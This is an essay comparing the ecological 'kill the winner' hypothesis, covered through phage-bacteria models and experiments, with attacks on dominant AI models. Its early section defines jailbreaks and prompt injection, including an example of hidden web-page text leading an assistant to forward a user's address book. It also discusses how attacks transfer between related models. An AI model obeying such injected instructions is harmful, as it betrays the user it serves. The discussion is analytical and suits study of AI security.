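# Kill-the-winner dynamics and attacks on dominant AI models

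## When attacks protect rare types

Kill the winner is a hypothesis in ecology about how many types of organism can coexist when one grows faster than the rest. It proposes that enemies specialising in one type, such as viruses, parasites and some predators, hold down the most successful type and so let its competitors survive. A small number of AI models serve most AI users, and attackers keep trying to get past those models' safeguards or turn them against their own users. If attackers mainly target the model with the most users, they may protect the variety of AI models much as viruses protect the variety of bacteria. But attacks may not have this effect, because they can harm small models as much as large ones, or leave the large one stronger than before.

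The comparison turns on a few distinctions that biologists drew in the twentieth century and still often confuse.

### Rare, few or new

Negative frequency dependence means that a type does worse as its frequency, or share of the population, rises. This protects rare types. Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, gives as the classic case a snail whose shells come in several colours. The song thrushes that eat the snails learn to look for the most common colour and tend to miss the others, so a rare colour spreads until it becomes the most common and the thrushes switch to it. *The co-evolution of anti-predator polymorphisms in sympatric populations* describes this process for two colours under the name apostatic selection, in which the predators' switching keeps both forms in the population. Fitzpatrick, Shook and Izally (2009), in *Frequency-dependent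 selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders*, tested the idea outdoors with food-bearing model salamanders, some striped and some plain, and found that wild birds selected against whichever form the experimenters had made common.

Under positive frequency dependence, by contrast, a type does better as its share rises. This favours the most common type, as when people join the messaging service that their friends already use. Enemies can also have this effect. In *Anti-apostatic selection by wild birds on quasi-natural morphs of the land snail*, Allen and Weale (2005) studied birds that fed disproportionately on the rarer forms of their prey, which reduces variety. An enemy's presence alone therefore does not show which types it protects.

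Density dependence is a third pattern, and the easiest to mistake for frequency dependence. How well a type does depends on its absolute number, whatever its share of the population. For example, a fungus spreads faster through a crowded field whether the variety planted there makes up a tenth of the country's crop or nine tenths.

The British geneticist J.B.S. Haldane used both ideas in his 1949 essay "Disease and evolution", reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). He argued that every species must have some check that grows stronger as the species becomes more crowded, or its numbers would rise without limit. Large predators usually breed too slowly to be that check, so Haldane thought it was more often a parasite. He also argued that parasites evolve much faster than their hosts and adapt to the host chemistry they meet most often. An individual with unusual chemistry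 therefore has an advantage, because "just because of its rarity it will be resistant to diseases" that strike most of its fellows. He concluded that disease favours variety within a species because it gives a genotype an advantage while it is rare, though he noted that such mechanisms are not very common.

Bryan Clarke developed the argument from the 1960s on, first for predators and then for parasites. The general term for it is the title of a 1964 paper he wrote with O'Donald, *Frequency-dependent selection*. A page by Scientific Computing Xpositions on how parasites help to keep their hosts diverse summarises the set-up of his 1976 parasite mechanism. Hosts come in two kinds, A and B, and each kind has its own parasites, which cannot infect the other. When A hosts are common, their parasites multiply. A hosts then suffer more and B hosts become more common, until the parasites of B multiply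 in turn. By 1979 Clarke was calling this sort of selection a "powerful, perhaps a dominant, factor maintaining genetic diversity". Brisson quotes these words but disagrees with how people have applied them.

Brisson accepts that negative frequency dependence is real and strong, but argues that biologists also credit it with effects that have other causes. His first example is Haldane's essay. He argues that Haldane's resistant host does well because the parasite has not yet evolved a way past its defence. The host benefits from the defence being new, and happens also to be rare. If a large group of migrants arrived, all carrying the new defence, they would be common from the first day and just as safe. The same distinction applies to influenza. A new strain that enters a population with a million existing infections has a share of 0.0001%, while the same strain in a population free of influenza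 has a share of 100%. It spreads equally well in both, because its spread depends on how many people lack immunity to it. The strains' shares of infections therefore play no part in why new strains replace old ones.

Brisson also disputes the geneticist Richard Lewontin's argument that frequency dependence must be everywhere because a genotype is so often "its own worst enemy". Brisson answers that this is true of crowding, which depends on absolute numbers rather than shares. To tell the two effects apart, he proposes adding food or space so that the habitat can hold more individuals, while keeping each type's share the same. The common type's relative position should improve if density was holding it back, but should not change if the cause was its share. Both effects occur in some populations. Minter, Watts and colleagues (2015) ran competitions between pairs of strains of a single-celled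 marine organism and found that rare strains tended to have an advantage, which grew as the population became denser (*Negative frequency-dependent selection is intensified at higher population densities in protist populations*).

A last alternative explanation for coexistence involves no enemies. Brisson imagines two variants, each better than the other in its own habitat, where one habitat is much larger. With 90 individuals of one variant and 10 of the other, the common variant can be growing fast while the rare one is not growing, yet both persist because each has a habitat where it does better. Similarly, a small AI model may survive because it is cheap, runs on a phone, or handles a language that the large models handle badly. Its survival alongside a heavily attacked leader would then not be evidence that the attacks had protected it.

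Brisson would limit the term "negative frequency-dependent selection" to variants within one population, and warns against applying it to whole communities of species. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, apply it more broadly to genotypes, life strategies and species, wherever a rise in relative abundance lowers per-capita success. AI models are neither alleles nor species, so only the broader usage can extend to them. The narrower usage is still useful because it requires anyone who claims a rare-type advantage to show that rarity is the cause.

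### Why copies of one AI model fail together

The terms for these attacks come from computer security. An exploit is a technique that uses a weakness in a system to make it do something its owner did not intend. For example, a corrupted document can give an attacker control of the computer that opens it. A jailbreak gets an AI model past its safeguards, as when a user presents a forbidden request as fiction and gets an answer that the plain request would not have produced. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. An assistant asked only to summarize a web page might forward the user's address book because invisible text on the page contains instructions to do so.

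An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. The company that runs the model loads the same weights onto thousands of machines, so an input that breaks one copy will tend to break them all. Most systems add some randomness to each reply, so an attack may not work every time, but its success rate is the same for every copy that runs in the same way. Businesses also wrap the same weights in different instructions and filters, but the weaknesses in the weights are still shared.

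Living populations are seldom as uniform as the copies of one AI model, which are closer to a cloned crop than to a wild species. Haldane pointed out that within a plant species one can generally find individuals that resist any given race of rust fungus, often because of one or a few pairs of genes. Growers can remove that protection by planting a monoculture, a population whose members are so alike that one attack or fault can affect nearly all of them. Haldane's example was the Gros Michel banana, a single clone that growers planted widely across the West Indies because it travelled well. It proved susceptible to a root fungus to which many other varieties are immune.

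Different models can also be alike if they belong to the same model lineage, a set of AI models that descend from a common base model or were trained on a common teacher's outputs. Training on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used it to pass some of R1's abilities to versions of two other model families, Qwen and Llama. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) argue that shared data, designs and teachers can give models with different names the same weak points. One sign of a shared weak point is transfer, which occurs when an attack made for one model or host also works against another. For example, a string of text tuned to defeat one company's chatbot might also defeat a competitor's. An attack built on model $j$ turns an input $x$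 into $A_j(x)$, and it transfers to model $k$ if $f_k(A_j(x)) \notin S_y$, meaning that model $k$'s output falls outside the set of safe answers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues regard transfer rates as an insufficient measure of shared weakness because each rate covers only one attack. Their own measure is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen fraction of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. A low value means that the models share their weaknesses.

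Uniformity helps the defender in one respect. An AI company can protect every user at once by changing the weights or filters on its own machines, although it cannot reach copies that other people have already downloaded. Defensive work that lowers the success rate of later attacks is called hardening. For example, a developer can collect last month's successful jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. No wild population can give all its members a new immune gene overnight, and Haldane's hosts could only "dodge" their minute enemies, as he put it, by producing new genotypes.

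### Four conditions

For attacks to preserve the variety of AI models in the way that kill the winner describes, four things have to be true together:

1. Attacks concentrate on the most common type.
2. Rarer types escape them.
3. The attacked type loses share even after its defenders respond.
4. The lost share goes to several rivals and not to one successor.

Attackers have reasons other than popularity for choosing a target. They may want the weakest model, the most capable one, or the one connected to the richest customers. If that model is also the most popular, its popularity will look like the cause of the attacks. Brisson makes a related objection to kill-the-winner itself, that the "winner" is often the type that puts its resources into growth at the expense of defence, and that type need not be the most numerous.

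A rare model may resist known jailbreaks only because it is new and nobody has worked on breaking it yet. That protection will fade with time, even if the model never gains a user. Researchers could separate the effects of novelty and rarity by testing models that are old but still rare. If attacks made for the dominant model also fail against these, something more durable than novelty is protecting them. If the old, rare models are easy to break, their small share gives them no protection, except perhaps that attackers are less interested in them.

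Attacks on a model don't necessarily reduce its share. Unlike an infected bacterium, which dies, a jailbroken model keeps running. The person who jailbroke it is often satisfied with the result, and the harm falls on someone else, so even the most jailbroken model in the world could lose no users over it. Prompt injection harms the user, who then has a reason to leave. For both kinds of attack, the number of attacks measures only effort, and the condition would be met only if the model's share fell after the repairs.

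The effect of attacks on variety depends as much on where departing users go as on whether they leave. Variety can be measured by the effective number of types, which is one divided by the sum of squared shares. It equals the actual number of types when all shares are equal. If a leader has 60% of users and four rivals have 10% each, the effective number is 2.5. If attacks then reduce the leader's share by 50 percentage points and the rivals divide those users equally, the effective number rises to 4.7. If one rival gains them all, the effective number is 2.5 again, and the market is as concentrated as before under a new leader. Dominant influenza strains replace one another in roughly this way.

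### A two-type model

A small model shows how these conditions pull against each other. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Two AI models compete. The leader has share $p$ and the rival has $1-p$. Apart from attacks, the leader's user base grows faster than the rival's by $s$ a month. Attackers divide their effort according to share, so attacks made for the leader cost it $kp$ in monthly growth, and attacks made for the rival cost the rival $k(1-p)$; the constant $k$ scales the losses. A fraction $t$ of each attack's damage transfers to the other model. The leader's total loss is then $k[p + t(1-p)]$ and the rival's is $k[(1-p) + tp]$. Subtract one from the other and the difference is $k(1-t)(2p-1)$. Since a share changes at the rate $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the two growth rates,

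$$\frac{dp}{dt'} = p(1-p)\,[\,s - k(1-t)(2p-1)\,],$$

where $t'$ is time in months, with a dash to keep it apart from transfer.

The leader gains while the bracket is positive and shrinks while it is negative. If $s$ is below $k(1-t)$, the bracket reaches zero at

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2k(1-t)},$$

and this mixture is stable: above it the leader loses share, and below it the leader gains. If $s$ equals or exceeds $k(1-t)$, the leader takes everything. Set $s = 0.05$ and $k = 0.20$ a month:

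| Transfer $t$ | Leader's final share | Effective number of types | Monthly change for a leader at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 1.88 | −0.99 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.60 | −0.27 points |
| 0.75 | 100% | 1.00 | +0.09 points |

Attacks limit how far the better product gets ahead, but it keeps its lead even when no damage transfers between models. When half the damage transfers, both models lose more growth (at the resting point, the leader's loss rises from 12.5 to 17.5 points of monthly growth, and the rival's from 7.5 to 12.5), yet the leader ends up larger than it would without transfer. The difference between the two losses protects the rival, and transfer shrinks that difference for any given lead while adding to the harm.

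The return to balance is also slow. With no transfer, a disturbance near the resting point takes about 11 months to shrink to 37% of its original size, and with $t = 0.5$ it takes about 27 months. If a new model displaces the leader every few months, the mixture might never have time to form.

Losses proportional to share have a precedent in *The advantage of sex*, a simulation study in which mortality rose linearly with a type's frequency. The study describes this rule as crude and as leaving out the parasite's own evolution and the delays that come with it. The equation here is similarly simplified. Its attackers switch targets instantly, while real ones need time to learn a new target. With enough delay, the shares could swing back and forth, as in Clarke's story of the two hosts, and might never settle. Because the equation includes only one rival, it also cannot show whether the lost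 share would spread across several rivals or go to a single successor.

The equation illustrates the difference between frequency and density. If both models doubled their users, $p$ would stay the same and nothing in the equation would change. If attackers instead targeted any model with more than, say, ten million users, growth in the whole market would push small rivals past that threshold even if their shares stayed the same, so a small share would no longer protect them.

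### When the leader can afford better defences

So far the leader has stood still under attack. In practice a popular model earns more money, and its developer sees more attacks and can learn from them. Let attempts to find a working exploit grow with share as $p^a$, and let success per attempt fall as $p^{-b}$. Because one exploit works against every copy, each user's expected loss follows the number of exploits found, which varies as

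$$p^a \times p^{-b} = p^{a-b}.$$

Losses rise with share only when $a$ exceeds $b$. With $a$ fixed at 1, doubling a model's share raises its losses by 41% if $b = 0.5$. If $b = 1$, its losses stay the same, however many people attack it. If $b = 1.5$, its losses fall by 29%, so attacks favour the dominant model, which is positive frequency dependence.

If $p^{a-b}$ replaces $p$ in the two-type model, with the same change for the rival and transfer kept at zero, the leader's final share rises from 62.5% when $a-b = 1$ to 67% when $a-b = 0.5$ and 95% when $a-b = 0.1$. When $a-b = 0$, the leader takes the whole market. A record of attempts can reveal $a$ but not $b$, so a report that the most popular model draws the most attacks does not show whether $a$ exceeds $b$. The condition is stricter for attacks that criminals must carry out victim by victim. Those attempts are spread over more users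 as the model grows, so $a$ must exceed $b$ by more than one before the individual user of a popular model is worse off.

Hardening and transfer together can reverse the mechanism, so that attacks help the dominant model. Haldane gave a biological example. Many wild hoofed animals in southern Africa carry trypanosomes, blood parasites that tsetse flies spread. The parasites probably kill some of these animals, but they make it impossible to bring in domestic cattle, which have no such tolerance. Haldane called such a parasite a powerful competitive weapon for the species that is partially immune to it. Similarly, a leading AI model could be hardened against attacks that still work on all the others. If hardening halves the damage of an attack on the leader, while three quarters of the original damage reaches an unhardened rival, then every attack aimed at the leader widens its lead.

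## Viruses and the fastest-growing bacteria

Seawater contains many types of bacteria that live on the same few nutrients, most of them scarce. The usual theory of competition predicts far fewer types. When two of them need the same nutrient, the one that can grow at the lower concentration uses it up until the other starves, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. The ecologist G.E. Hutchinson described this puzzle in 1961 for the drifting organisms of the sea, and it became known as the paradox of the plankton. *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model* (Xue and Goldenfeld, 2017) sorts the proposed solutions into two groups. In one group, competition never finishes, because the weather changes before the best competitor has won or because different patches of water have different winners. In the other, which includes kill the winner, interactions such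 as predation stop the best competitor from taking everything.

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A lytic phage sticks to a cell, copies itself inside and bursts the cell open, releasing many new phages. Each phage can infect only some bacteria. Phages cause an estimated 20% to 80% of microbial deaths, according to *Mechanisms of Multi-strain Coexistence in Host-Phage Systems with Nested Infection Networks* (Jover, Cortez and Weitz, 2013).

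### One virus for each host

Thingstad and Lignell (1997), in *Theoretical models for the control of bacterial growth rate, abundance, diversity*, asked what limits the growth of marine bacteria and what kills them. They compared four classes of model built from three kinds of shortage (carbon, phosphate and nitrogen) and two causes of death (single-celled predators and viruses). All four classes assumed that the predators control the total number of bacteria. Under this assumption, viruses appeared to control the diversity of the bacteria in every class. In two classes, viruses affected neither the total number of bacteria nor how fast the community grew. Thingstad (2000), in *Elements of a theory for the mechanisms controlling abundance, diversity*, developed this into a theory in which one predator eats all bacteria alike and each virus kills a single type.

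Korytowski and Smith (2018), in *Permanence and Stability of a Kill the Winner Model in Marine Ecology*, analyse a version with $n$ types of bacteria that compete for the same resource. Each type has its own virus except type $n$, which resists them all. With the loss rates gathered into single symbols, their equations are

$$\frac{dB_i}{dt} = B_i(r_i - w - aB) - \phi_i B_i V_i - \alpha B_i Y$$

$$\frac{dV_i}{dt} = V_i(\beta_i \phi_i B_i - d_i)$$

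$$\frac{dB_n}{dt} = B_n(r_n - w - aB) - \alpha B_n Y$$

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = Y(\alpha \rho B - g).$$

$B_i$ is the number of cells of type $i$ per millilitre, $V_i$ the number of its viruses, $Y$ the number of grazers and $B$ the total number of bacteria. Type $i$ grows at rate $r_i$, reduced by the rate $w$ at which moving water carries cells away and by a crowding term $aB$. The adsorption rate $\phi_i$ measures how readily a virus finds and sticks to its host. The burst size $\beta_i$ is the number of new viruses from one dead cell, and $d_i$ is the rate at which free viruses decay or wash away. Grazers eat every type at the same rate $\alpha$, convert what they eat into new grazers with efficiency $\rho$, and die or wash away at rate $g$.

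At a steady state no population changes, so each equation equals zero. The equation for the virus then gives the number of its hosts:

$$B_i^* = \frac{d_i}{\beta_i \phi_i}.$$

This result does not depend on the host's growth rate. If there are more hosts than $B_i^*$, the average virus leaves more than one successor, and the viruses multiply until the hosts fall back to that number. If there are fewer, the viruses die faster than they reproduce, and the hosts recover.

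The growth rate affects the viruses instead. Types $i$ and $n$ suffer the same crowding, washout and grazing, so subtracting one equation from the other cancels all three and leaves

$$V_i^* = \frac{r_i - r_n}{\phi_i}.$$

A faster-growing host therefore supports more viruses while its own number stays the same. The grazer's equation fixes the total number of bacteria at $g/(\alpha\rho)$, and the number of resistant bacteria is that total minus the bacteria of all other types.

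For example, suppose that viruses disappear at a rate of 1 per day, that a burst releases 50 of them and that the adsorption rate is $10^{-7}$ mL per day. Each virus then holds its host at $1/(50 \times 10^{-7})$, or 200,000 cells per mL. If the grazers keep the total at one million, there is room for five types at that number, four with viruses and one without. With invented growth rates, and with crowding and washout too small to matter, the community looks like this:

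| Type | Growth rate per day | Bacteria per mL | Its viruses per mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 200,000 | 4 million |
| B | 0.8 | 200,000 | 3 million |
| C | 0.7 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| D | 0.6 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| E (resistant) | 0.5 | 200,000 | none |

If type A's growth rate doubled to 1.8 per day, it would still have 200,000 cells per mL, but its viruses would increase from 4 million to 13 million. Without viruses, grazers would multiply until they ate A as fast as it grew. The other four types could not replace their losses at that rate of grazing, so the effective number of types would drop from five to one.

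In the table, viruses outnumber bacteria ten to one and kill 200,000 of the 700,000 new bacterial cells that appear in each millilitre every day, or 29%. Real seawater has similar proportions. *Intraguild predation reduces bacterial species richness and loosens the viral loop* (Miki and Yamamura, 2005) reports that Thingstad's theory reproduced the observed ratio of about ten to one and viral losses of 10 to 50% of bacterial production. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the theory because these are totals for the whole community, and we can infer little from them about whether each virus limits its own host's population.

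Strictly speaking, this mechanism is density dependence. A's viruses begin to multiply when A passes 200,000 cells per mL, whatever A's share of the community. The mechanism resembles negative frequency dependence only because the grazers hold the total constant, so a type's number and its share rise together. If the grazers became less efficient and the total doubled to 2 million cells per mL, types A to D would stay at 200,000 each and the resistant type would grow to 1.2 million, or 60% of the community. The effective number of types would fall from 5 to 2.5.

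### Winners and the most numerous types

In that larger community, the slowest-growing type is the most numerous. The "winner" is the type that would take over if it had no enemies, and Brisson pointed out that it need not be the most numerous. *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* (2015) makes the same point about a more detailed model, in which viruses cause most deaths among the fastest-growing strains while other strains dominate in number. It also suggests that many of the apparently dormant bacteria in the open sea may be strains whose defences greatly slow their growth, and may not be short of food.

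The formula for $V_i^*$ gives a positive number of viruses only if the resistant type grows more slowly than type $i$. If type E grew at 0.65 per day instead of 0.5, it would support enough grazers to drive out type D, which grows at 0.6, even if D had no viruses. If E grew at 0.95, it would drive out all four other types. In this theory, coexistence therefore requires a trade-off in which better defence means slower growth. *Optimal Defense Strategies in an Idealized Microbial Food Web* describes the same arrangement among larger organisms, where ecologists call it keystone predation. A selective enemy keeps the best competitor from using up the resource, which leaves some for slower-growing types that defend themselves better.

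The trade-off between resistance and growth plausibly arises because many phages attach to surface proteins that the cell also uses to take in food. A cell that alters or loses such a protein escapes the phage but feeds less well. Resistance does not always slow growth, however. Blazanin and Turner, in *Community context matters for bacteria-phage ecology and evolution*, review an experiment in which *Klebsiella* bacteria evolved a higher growth rate when they lived with a phage, which they call a "trade-up". A type that could gain both resistance and speed would outcompete the others, and its viruses would not help its competitors.

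### Viruses with several hosts

The model's other strong assumption is that each virus infects only one type. Korytowski and Smith report that Thingstad himself saw this as a weakness. Jover and colleagues reanalysed 38 studies of which phages infect which bacteria and found that the host ranges often overlap in a regular pattern. In this pattern, which they call nested, the most specialised phage infects only the most susceptible host, the next infects that host and one more, and so on up to a generalist that infects them all. A phage that infects several hosts is the biological counterpart of an attack that transfers between AI models.

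Jover and colleagues worked out when all the types in a nested network can coexist. Let $h_j$ be the host density that virus $j$ needs to replace itself, which is again its decay rate divided by the product of its burst size and adsorption rate. For example, suppose three viruses need 200,000, 500,000 and 900,000 cells per mL. The first infects only host A and holds it at 200,000. The second infects A and B and holds their total at 500,000, so B settles at 300,000. The third infects all three hosts and holds their total at 900,000, so C settles at 400,000.

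These numbers are positive only because the viruses with more hosts are worse at using them. If the second virus also needed just 200,000 cells, host A alone would support it and B's population would fall to zero. Coexistence in Jover and colleagues' model therefore requires a trade-off on each side: a virus with more hosts must be less efficient, and a bacterium that fewer viruses can infect must grow more slowly. The generalist's requirement must also be below the total number of cells that the environment can support. In one of their simulations with two hosts, the better-defended host also grew faster, and the other host went extinct, followed by the specialist virus that lived on it.

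Korytowski and Smith found that a nested network satisfying these trade-offs is, if anything, more stable than the original model, because every population settles at its steady value. So transfer between hosts does not prevent coexistence by itself, but it does when attacking many hosts brings the attacker no disadvantage.

*Sustainable Diversity of Phage-Bacteria Systems* (Mitarai, Marantos and Sneppen, 2023) summarises results from the same researchers' 2022 model, which imposes no orderly pattern on which phages attack which bacteria. All the bacteria eat the same food, and new bacteria and phages arrive one at a time. Each newcomer gets a random set of links, so a phage may attack several hosts with different strengths. The community settles before the next newcomer arrives.

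In this version, called "eliminate the winner", a fast grower can disappear entirely through what ecologists call apparent competition. This happens when a phage multiplies on a slow-growing host that tolerates it well and also infects a fast-growing host that is highly susceptible. The slow host keeps the phage numerous even when the fast host is nearly gone, so the fast host never recovers. This could not happen in the original model, because a virus with a single host becomes rare when its host does.

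New bacteria in these simulations often reached large populations soon after arrival, then lost ground as more competitors and phages arrived. Populations at or below about 10% of the environment's capacity lasted much longer. Part of this pattern comes from how the modellers built the system, so it is weaker evidence that success attracts enemies than it first appears. A newcomer that establishes itself has by definition done well against the phages already present, but later phages are linked to bacteria at random, and some will infect it. Its early advantage therefore comes partly from being new, which Brisson distinguished from the advantage of being rare.

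Size can also protect bacteria. Mitarai and colleagues infected colonies of different sizes with a phage and found that colonies of more than about 100,000 cells at the first attack survived and kept growing, while smaller ones did not. Cells at the surface absorb the phages before they reach the inside. As a colony grows, its surface gains cells more slowly than its interior, so past a certain size the colony grows faster than the phages can kill it. A well-mixed model leaves out this effect, which is the opposite of kill the winner because the largest colonies survive best.

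### Chance, crashes and coevolution

Korytowski and Smith proved that in their equations every population eventually stays above some minimum number, wherever it starts. The populations may keep cycling, but their long-run averages equal the steady-state values. However, the proof treats cell numbers as continuous, so a population can fall to a thousandth of a cell and grow back, when a real population would be extinct.

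To test how much this matters, Xue and Goldenfeld simplified the model to ten strains of bacteria, each with its own virus, and removed the grazer. When they solved the equations for continuous densities, small disturbances died away and all twenty populations returned to their steady state. They then simulated the same system from that steady state, one birth, infection or death at a time. Strains disappeared by chance, and their viruses then died out for lack of hosts. All the bacteria were extinct by about time 74, long enough for a cell line to divide roughly seventy times.

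The result depends on small populations. With the rates that Xue and Goldenfeld chose, the steady state is about 25 cells per strain, compared with 200,000 per millilitre in the example above. They acknowledge that a well-mixed model applies only to a small neighbourhood, and that organisms from the surrounding water can restock a place where they have died out. The simulation therefore shows only that the stability of the equations does not carry over to small, isolated populations.

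In the next version of the model, a cell or a virus can mutate into the neighbouring strain, so an extinct strain can reappear. At very low mutation rates, the community still collapses before useful mutants appear. At an intermediate rate (0.015, when growth rates range from 0.75 to 1.2 in the same units of time), most strains stay close to extinction while one at a time becomes dominant. A mutant succeeds if it happens to meet few of its viruses when it first appears. Its viruses then catch up and reduce its numbers, and another strain takes its place. All ten strains remain near their steady numbers together only at high mutation rates.

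In the intermediate case, many strains become dominant in turn, but at most moments only one is common. When it declines, the next dominant strain gains most of what it loses. This would look like kill the winner to anyone who watched a single dominant strain rise and fall, even though few strains are common at the same time. Steady coexistence appeared at a mutation rate of 1, where a cell changes strain about as often as it divides. Real bacteria acquire new defences far more slowly.

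Viruses may also arrive in sudden epidemics, as diseases do in the boom and bust of crop varieties. Suppose that an epidemic kills all but one in a thousand cells of a type, and that the chance of an epidemic striking a type is proportional to its share of the community. After each crash, the remaining bacteria grow until the water is full again. Let $T$ be the average time between crashes of any type, $c_i$ the proportion of crashes that strike type $i$, and $\bar{r}$ the long-run growth rate a type needs just to hold its share when it suffers no crashes. A type that survives in the long run must make up its losses through faster growth:

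$$(r_i - \bar{r})\,T = c_i \ln 1000.$$

A type that grows more slowly than $\bar{r}$ dies out. The proportions $c_i$ add up to one, which determines $\bar{r}$ and how many types survive. With the five growth rates in the table above, all five types survive if crashes come every 5 days on average, three survive if they come every 20 days, and only the fastest survives if they come every 70 days. More types survive when crashes are more frequent because each crash of a dominant type gives the rare ones a chance to multiply.

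The enemies in this version respond to each type's share of the community, so this is negative frequency dependence in the strict sense. The fastest grower is also the most common type on average. With a crash every 5 days, it averages 34% of the community, and the slowest averages about 6%. The slower types persist because epidemics strike common types more often. If epidemics struck large and small types equally often, every type would lose the same amount on average and the fastest would eventually win.

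### Laboratory tests

Biologists study phages and bacteria in chemostats, vessels into which fresh nutrients flow at a steady rate while the same volume of culture flows out. *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* describes what theory predicts will happen there. A single strain of bacteria first grows until it has used nearly all of the limiting nutrient. When a phage arrives, it kills most of the bacteria, and the unused nutrient builds up. A resistant mutant can then spread even if it grows fairly slowly. The original strain survives alongside the mutant because the leftover nutrient lets it grow fast enough to replace the cells the phage kills.

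Any phage that evolves a way to infect the abundant resistant strain can then multiply on it. Each round of this arms race adds a strain of bacteria and a strain of phage and leaves less unused nutrient than the last. The arms race ends when the newest resistant strain is too scarce to support another phage.

*What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* cites Bohannan and Lenski's chemostat experiments with bacteria and phages for the central prediction, that a fast, susceptible type can coexist with a slower, defended one. Such experiments test the mechanism under close to ideal conditions, with one nutrient, constant mixing and few enemies. They show that it can work, but not how much of the variety in the sea it accounts for. There is also an old mismatch between the two settings, since laboratory cultures tend to end up with few phages and many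 resistant bacteria, while natural waters have many phages and many susceptible bacteria. The paper explains this as the difference between an early and a late stage of the same arms race. That is possible, but the explanation leaves open how long the late stage takes to arrive. Without that figure, almost any mixture of resistant and susceptible strains could fit the theory.

Experiments with more species give less regular results. Blazanin and Turner reviewed those with three or more species of bacteria in which the researchers compared a host and its phage with and without the other species:

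- Gómez and Buckling grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with its phage in soil. Among other soil bacteria, the phage reduced its host, as kill the winner requires. Without them, the host was more numerous when the phage was present, and nobody has explained why.
- Johnke and colleagues used a model of a wastewater community. The phage alone reduced its *Klebsiella* host, and so did the competing bacteria alone. Together they drove the host extinct.
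- Mumford and Friman studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with species that accompany it in burn and lung infections. The phage reduced the host when it grew alone. In mixed cultures the phage reduced it, made no difference or increased it, depending on the competitor and on the strain of the host.

The *Klebsiella* result is closest to eliminate-the-winner dynamics, though here competitors eliminated the weakened host, and the phage did not need a second host to persist. Blazanin and Turner also describe work by De Sordi and colleagues on a phage of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The phage evolved the ability to infect a new strain only in mice with a normal gut community, where a third strain served as an intermediate host. Host diversity thus helped the phage spread to a new strain. Most kill-the-winner models treat diversity as an effect of the enemies and do not allow for it to help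 them in this way.

These experiments all mainly measured one host and its phage, but kill the winner is a claim about the whole community. Testing it directly would require adding phages to a mixed community and checking whether the share the host lost went to several other types.

### Strains and species in the sea

Field studies usually identify marine bacteria by a standard gene that distinguishes species but not strains. This is a problem because many phages infect only some strains of a species. If each phage controls a strain, a species can be very common even though no single strain is. This might be true of SAR11, a group of bacteria that is abundant in the sea despite being susceptible to phages.

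*What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* gives an illustrative calculation with three species, each with several strains under viral control. One species ends up with 86% of the cells, and the other two have 10% and 4%. The effective number of species is only 1.3, although viruses limit every susceptible strain. The dominant species gives up little growth for its defences, so it can maintain many abundant strains. Enemies can therefore preserve variety within a species while one species still dominates the community.

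The same paper concedes that clear support for kill the winner, or a clear rebuttal, has been "evasive", and suggests that confusing strains with species is part of the reason. But if viruses control strains and not species, kill the winner no longer directly explains why so many species coexist, which was the original puzzle.

*Critically evaluating the relative importance of phage in shaping microbial community composition* (2024), a later review of theory and data, is more sceptical and calls the evidence for the importance of phages mixed. On ecological timescales, it finds that the mixture of bacteria often changes for other reasons and the phages change in response. Phages do affect the diversity of strains within species, according to the review, but there is no strong evidence so far that these changes alter the balance between species. A time series in which a bacterium declines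 as its phage increases therefore doesn't prove that the phage caused the decline, because a change in food or temperature could have started it.

The effect might be weaker in nature than in the equations, for several reasons. *Antagonistic Mobile Genetic Elements Can Counteract Each Other's Effects* (Castledine, Newbury and colleagues, 2023) points out that bacteria carry many phages and other mobile genetic elements at once, and that these can cancel out each other's influence on the community. Miki and Yamamura propose that predators also weaken the effect by destroying viruses, a hypothesis they call "kill the killer of the winner". In the formula for host numbers, if predators destroy enough viruses to raise the viral loss rate from 1 to 2 per day, each virus holds its host at 400,000 cells per mL instead of 200,000. A community of one million then has room for three types instead of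 five, with two at 400,000 and a resistant one making up the remaining 200,000.

### Piggyback the winner

Temperate phages can insert their genes into a bacterium's DNA instead of killing it at once. The genes are then copied each time the cell divides, and the host usually becomes immune to related phages. Biologists had generally thought that phages enter this dormant state when hosts are scarce and kill when hosts are plentiful, which fits kill the winner. Knowles, Silveira and colleagues (2016), in *Lytic to temperate switching of viral communities*, argued that phages instead tend to enter the dormant state at high host densities, because they do better by multiplying along with a successful host than by destroying it. They named this account piggyback the winner.

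Knowles and colleagues' first evidence came from counts of microbes and virus-like particles in 223 samples from coral reefs in the Pacific and Atlantic. The number of viruses per microbe fell from about 25 to about 2 as microbes increased from roughly 100,000 to more than 6 million per mL, whereas it should have risen if more hosts meant more killing. The slope of viruses against microbes on logarithmic scales was 0.59, so ten times as many microbes came with about four times as many viruses. They then compiled data from 22 other studies and found slopes significantly below 1 in eight of eleven environments, including soil, sediment and the open ocean.

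They also incubated seawater from a pristine reef at Palmyra for 120 hours and from a degraded bay for 72 hours, after filtering out the single-celled predators. The microbes multiplied, but the ratio of viruses to microbes did not rise significantly. Lastly, they sequenced the viruses from 24 reefs and found that genes typical of temperate phages were more common where microbes were denser.

If this account is right, kill the winner has no basis wherever bacteria are most abundant. In the five-type example, suppose the fastest-growing type acquires a dormant phage that makes it immune without slowing its growth. It then drives out the other four, just as it would without viruses. Knowles and colleagues expect such immunity to reduce the host's fitness less than resistance by mutation does. They add that the phage's genes might also help the host escape predators. The phage would then be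 an asset to its host, like the parasites in Haldane's wild cattle country.

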